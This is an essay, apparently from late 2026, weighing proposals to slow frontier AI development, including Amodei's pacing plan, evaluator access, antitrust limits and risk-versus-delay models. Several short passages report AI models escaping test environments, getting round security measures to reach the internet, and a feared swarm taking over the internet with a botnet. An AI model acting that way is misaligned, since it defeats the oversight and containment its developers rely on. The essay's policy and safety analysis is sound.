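Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

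1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
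3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In terms of the payoff tables, evaluators raise the chance of catching a cheat. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need to be inside the company, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning is sound because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before selling it.

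Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were still too weak to teach developers much about alignment. He now believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable view of alignment research, but he overlooks that governments could have prepared inspections and negotiated with China in 2023 without waiting for more capable models.

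The size of the lead over China also limits how much time Amodei's plan can gain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). If American companies used up all of it, they would gain at most a year, the low end of what he wants. Gaining more time would require an agreement with China or slowing China down.

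### Five principles for a law

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law for developers at or near the frontier. Its five principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
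3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has promised voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier developer.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

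The law would set a minimum, so states could go further in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

The fifth principle could turn into a halt. If nobody could show that safety had kept up with a model's capabilities, the government would have to block that model until somebody could. But development would continue by default, whereas a political halt would stop it by default and allow exceptions.

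Amodei still rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a strong reason for democracies not to stop alone for long, but a weak objection to a pause that China verifiably joined. The second also counts against the slowdown he proposes, since both would delay the benefits, so the main question is how long the delay lasts. The third is the least well supported, since Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September that the company did not yet have a plan.

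### How rivals responded

Berkowitz describes the reactions to the essay on 12 September. Within an hour or so Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that afternoon. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

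OpenAI had already started slowing its training. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet.

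Altman had also promised to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised.

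Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the promise remains unfulfilled. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

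Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other steps the company has taken. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

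Google and xAI both signed the White House Accord, but there is less public evidence of a slowdown at either company. The day before Amodei published Part 2, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow, for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow", Altman wrote in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would slow the improvement of AI but would not by itself limit how capable it becomes.

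Developers cannot keep to a common limit of either kind unless they can measure it. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that it will be hard to get every frontier developer to agree. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, and Amodei has called them a useful yardstick. A shared measure would make cheating easier to define, though companies might learn to improve the abilities it doesn't capture.

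### Does pacing leave the danger in place?

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow the car, but Häggström wants to stop it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day wait would gain us 6 × 14 = 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and all progress ceases during each wait.

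Even that is probably too generous, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects with a model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
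|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that delaying one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay.

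Lifland still likes waiting periods, partly because companies need practice at slowing down. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, more time than any American lead can provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but go as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei's restraint also depends on what rivals do, but he would keep building while he seeks an agreement.

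Häggström goes further and rejects Amodei's condition for adopting the 60- to 90-day wait, which is that competitors adopt it too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Amodei's best defence is that a company that slows down unconditionally gives its rivals no extra reason to join it. But that hardly justifies waiting only 14 days. If Anthropic is even a month ahead of its closest American rival, it could probably wait longer without losing its lead.

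### Do the companies gain from a slowdown?

Leading companies could benefit from rules like these even if the danger is real. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from The Conversation, lists several ways. A voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. Leading companies could also earn back some of their enormous spending before paying for the next generation of AI, and could blame safety if progress slowed for other reasons.

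In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas evaluators working under a voluntary agreement have no such backing.

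Amodei's proposed law would partly address Karpf's objection, since it would let the government block a model. It also includes terms a self-interested company would not want, such as stricter state laws and full liability. And Anthropic did slow down somewhat before any law required it, as Sacks had demanded. But the sacrifice may have been small, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the six-week delay. That could mean investors expected the delay to cost little, or that they value caution, in which case the company could afford to be more cautious.

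### Antitrust law

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down may not be allowed to agree to do so. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay better products can look like a cartel.

Saying that the agreement is for safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

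Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but it would be simpler for a regulator to set the same limit for every developer, because developers would then not need an agreement. Both solutions require political action, which the build-first side doubts will come in time. Until then, each company can slow down on its own, share safety research and let evaluators in. A public offer to slow down if rivals do is riskier, because American regulators can treat an invitation to collude as illegal in itself.

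### Does slowing down help China?

Sacks and others object that adversaries without the same concerns will catch up. Trump rejected the September proposal for the same reason. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to help keep advanced chip technology from China.

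The objection is weak against the delays companies have made so far. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of that lead, and less if Chinese developers depend on American models to improve. The objection is much stronger against a delay of a year or two. Amodei wants both tighter export controls and talks with Beijing, but the controls that gain time may also make China less willing to cooperate.

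### One project instead of many

A joint international project could replace the race. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a single institution, supported by many governments, to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such development everywhere else. In 1946, Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed much the same for dangerous nuclear work.

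Sharing the benefits could help even if the projects stayed separate, because a government that expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to fear that success. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 90% with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1. If a guaranteed share of the winnings reduced enmity to 0.1, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

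Rival countries have worked together on hard technologies before. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER is more than a decade behind schedule. A similar delay might be an advantage in a joint project to build superintelligence, as long as nobody outside the project could overtake it. But fusion reactors have not yet given any country wealth or military power, so ITER's members have had little reason to leave and build one alone.

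The consortium would need to stop everyone else from building advanced AI, so it would require much the same inspections as a political halt. Hausenloy and his co-authors leave aside whether governments would agree to this. Members would also have to share valuable secrets with rivals, and whoever controlled the project would have no competitor to restrain them. A single project could still lose control of its AI, though it would have more time to prevent that.

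Companies could cooperate on a smaller scale. In its 2018 *Charter*, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It suggested this might apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values qualified.

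### Preparing society for harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less interested in who builds the most capable AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

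Resilience might include repairing old software, detecting new diseases sooner and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI models. For example, an email provider can block fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them or which model they used. Such defences have an advantage over measures that depend on every developer being careful. A country can also become more resilient without getting China's agreement or first settling whether superintelligence is close.

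The three researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. People may have time to adapt if that gap persists, but perhaps not if it closes quickly.

Resilience is most useful against misuse and limited accidents. It would help much less against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for whatever weaknesses remained. Even for ordinary misuse, preparation takes time. A power company that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment gains little from a six-week delay in AI development, so people who favour resilience have good reason to want a longer delay.

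## Which assumptions decide the answer?

The answer depends mainly on how much a careful developer in the lead would reduce the risk, how much its presence would make rivals hurry, and whether its staying out would make a halt more likely. The overall danger of AI, which people argue about most, has little effect on whether a careful developer should build, but much more on how long a delay would be justified.

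### A simple comparison

Suppose a careful developer can either build advanced AI or abstain and campaign for a halt. An effective halt prevents catastrophe. Without one, somebody builds superintelligence, and the risk depends on who leads. The chance of catastrophe is then:

- If the developer builds: (1 − Hb) × [L × Rc + (1 − L) × Rb]
- If it abstains: (1 − Ha) × Ra

The table defines each symbol and gives it a starting value. These values are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows the value at which building and abstaining would be equally risky if the other values stayed the same.

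| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Hb: chance of an effective halt if the careful developer builds | 10% | 5.9% |
| Ha: chance of an effective halt if it abstains and campaigns | 20% | 23.5% |
| L: chance that it leads if it builds | 30% | 22.2% |
| Rc: risk if it leads | 15% | 18.9% |
| Rb: risk if it builds but others lead | 30% | 31.7% |
| Ra: risk if it abstains and others lead | 30% | 28.7% |

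If the developer builds and there is no halt, it has a 30% chance of leading, which carries a 15% risk, and a 70% chance of following, which carries a 30% risk. The average risk is 25.5%, and the 10% chance of a halt reduces this to 23.0%. If the developer abstains, the 20% chance of a halt reduces the 30% risk to 24.0%, so building is slightly safer.

Small changes reverse the result. If abstaining raises the chance of a halt to 30%, the risk falls to 21.0%, and abstaining is safer. Abstaining is also safer if that chance stays at 20% but competition raises the risk from other developers to 35%, because building then carries a risk of 26.1%.

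On these break-even values, opponents of building have an easier case to make about racing than about politics. For the political case, abstaining has to raise the chance of a halt from 10% to more than 23.5%. It's hard to believe that one company could do this by leaving the field, though several leaving together might. But competition only has to raise the risk from other developers by 1.7 percentage points to cancel the benefit of building.

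A company's political conduct could also decide whether building is less risky than abstaining. If a builder campaigned for a halt as effectively as an abstainer, the chance of a halt would be 20% either way, and building would carry a 20.4% risk. If the builder's lobbying instead cut the chance of a halt to 5%, building would carry a 24.2% risk, slightly more than abstaining.

Which choice is safer depends on the proportion by which each reduces the risk, not on the overall level of danger. A careful developer who leads halves the risk, but has only a 30% chance of leading, so building reduces the risk by 15% on average. Abstaining reduces the chance that there is no halt from 90% to 80%, a reduction of 11%. If all three risks were a tenth as large, building would still be slightly safer, with a risk of 2.3% compared with 2.4% for abstaining. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is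 can therefore agree about building, provided they agree about these proportions.

### What the comparison leaves out

A halt would leave some risk, because somebody may break it or build superintelligence after it ends. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the United States and China adopt something like his group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If a halt left the same risk, building would carry a risk of about 24.5% and abstaining 27.0%. Abstaining would then have to raise the chance of a halt to 37% to be as safe as building. The chance would have to be higher still if enforcing the halt could start a war.

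Misuse fits the formula badly because the risk of misuse depends on the least careful developer as well as the leader. The formula also omits lasting tyranny, unless "catastrophe" includes it. Either a careful company's success or the enforcement of a halt could lead to such tyranny.

The comparison also treats a risk that a developer creates as equivalent to one it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks imposing a risk on people requires their consent might accept building only if it were much safer than abstaining, and one percentage point would not be enough. None of the six values is known precisely enough to establish such a small difference.

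### How much does delay cost?

The formula also leaves out the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work drew attention to the risk of human extinction, argues that this is a reason to accept considerable danger. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

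Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it works and keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below about 97% (because (1 − risk) × 1,400 must be greater than 40). This result depends heavily on the assumption of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

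Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of his results:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

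Waiting is pointless when safety progress is slow, unless the risk is very high, and it soon becomes unnecessary when progress is fast. Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

If launching advanced AI has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year reduces it by about two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and loss are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less.

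Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and pausing before full deployment, often for a few months to a few years. He likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on this pause, because the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

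He is more worried about a government ban. An early pause might seem pointless and discourage a later one. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. The main argument for a late pause has a similar weakness, because it assumes that competitors will allow one just when superintelligence seems closest.

### Problems with Bostrom's estimate

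Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. He gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The true wait would be a little shorter, because death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. Even someone who cares only about existing people could therefore support a delay of several years, if safety research reduces the risk that quickly.

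Bostrom also assumes in the model that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects less advanced AI to have little immediate effect on death rates, partly because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach everyone. Superintelligence might shorten these delays, but some would probably remain.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and writes in a note to an online version that the analysis he set aside "might never get done". Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He is guessing, but Bostrom has no survey showing otherwise. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence.

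Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, although Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This fear has some basis, because Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though his summary also mentioned the case for slowing down at the very end.

People who care mainly about humanity's long-term future should usually wait longer. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year's risk from other catastrophes. For example, if the risk from other catastrophes is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%.

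A delay that long could fail for practical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. It also raises concerns about hidden chips, cheaper hardware and other dangers that AI might help prevent. It concludes that these considerations suggest delaying for "decades and not centuries".

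### Longer lives and greater wealth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction society should accept for faster economic growth. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

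People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point they should stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar, society should use the AI for 40 years. It would become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.
- If doubling income reduces the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years. It would be 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

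If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case, because ten divided by two is five, and a year of life is already worth more than five times annual consumption.

In a second model, society accepts a single risk of extinction at the beginning. Jones compares several benefits of AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Using the more cautious assumption about money, he gets these limits:

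| What successful AI achieves | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 7.1% |
| 10% annual growth and half the death rate | 29.0% |

As people get richer, each extra purchase eventually adds almost nothing to their lives, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Extra years of life keep their value much better. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that preventing deaths is the best reason to take a large risk, and that greater wealth is a much weaker reason.

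Delay might do less harm if governments allowed specialised medical AI while restricting the most dangerous systems, because people could get some of the cures without the full risk. MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions for medicine, and Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group would pause development once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to develop cures and grow the economy. Such AI may be dangerous too, but the group thinks developers could probably keep it under control.

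Jones mostly compares using AI now with never using it, so we can't use his limits to decide whether to wait. He acknowledges that delay may be best if it makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses that allow time for safety progress. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was best for some values in the model. *Modifying Jones’ AI Dilemma Model* also raises the problem that society may be unable to make a collective decision about AI.

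Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it would also prevent future generations from existing. They should accept less risk than the table allows, unless they expect AI to benefit those generations enough to compensate.

### Where the main camps disagree

The people in this dispute would put different values into the comparison. Few have published numbers for every part of it, so most of the figures below are illustrations of their views.

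Defenders of building first, such as Amodei, think one company abstaining would do almost nothing to bring about a halt. If the chance of a halt is 5% whatever the company does, and the other starting values stay the same, the risk is 24.2% if the company builds and 28.5% if it abstains. Under this assumption, building is always safer if a careful leader reduces the risk at all and its presence does not make other developers more dangerous.

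MIRI thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. If that risk is 95% in every case, then with the starting chances of a halt, the overall risk is 85.5% if careful developers build and 76.0% if they abstain. On this view, a careful leader does not reduce the risk, so even a small increase in the chance of a halt makes abstaining the safer choice. The benefits of superintelligence add little to the case for building, because almost certainly no one would survive to enjoy them.

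Kokotajlo has published more of the relevant numbers. 80,000 Hours reports that he and his co-authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare reports that he has changed his estimate of how likely politicians are to adopt it. He also thinks developers are more likely than not to lose control of AI if they keep racing.

Suppose the risk is 60% without an agreement and his 15% with one. Raising the chance of an agreement from 5% to 20% would reduce the overall risk from about 58% to 51%. If a careful developer left the chance of an agreement at 5% and had a 30% chance of leading, its leadership would have to cut the risk without an agreement from 60% to about 36% to reduce the overall risk by the same amount.

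People who want restraint also disagree about how much is best. Kokotajlo prefers a slowdown to a complete shutdown, mainly because he expects a shutdown to collapse eventually. But in a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), one of its authors wrote that a shutdown "might even be better". Some critics in the same discussion want to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes an argument by MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that a halt is the best strategy, and suggests that a halt depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives. But how likely the conditions are matters more than how many there are. A plan that needs five independent things to happen, each 90% likely, has a 59% chance of working, while a plan that needs only one thing that is 20% likely has a 20% chance.

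Trump and others who mainly want to beat China see little risk of catastrophe and a large benefit from winning, so comparing extinction risks would not change their minds. They would have to become more worried about AI or less worried about losing to China.

New evidence can change several of these values at once. If researchers found that alignment was much harder than expected, careful leadership would reduce the risk by less and governments would probably become more willing to impose a halt, both of which would favour abstaining. If a large secret foreign project were discovered, a halt would look less likely, but everyone else might also hurry, so the discovery would not clearly favour building.
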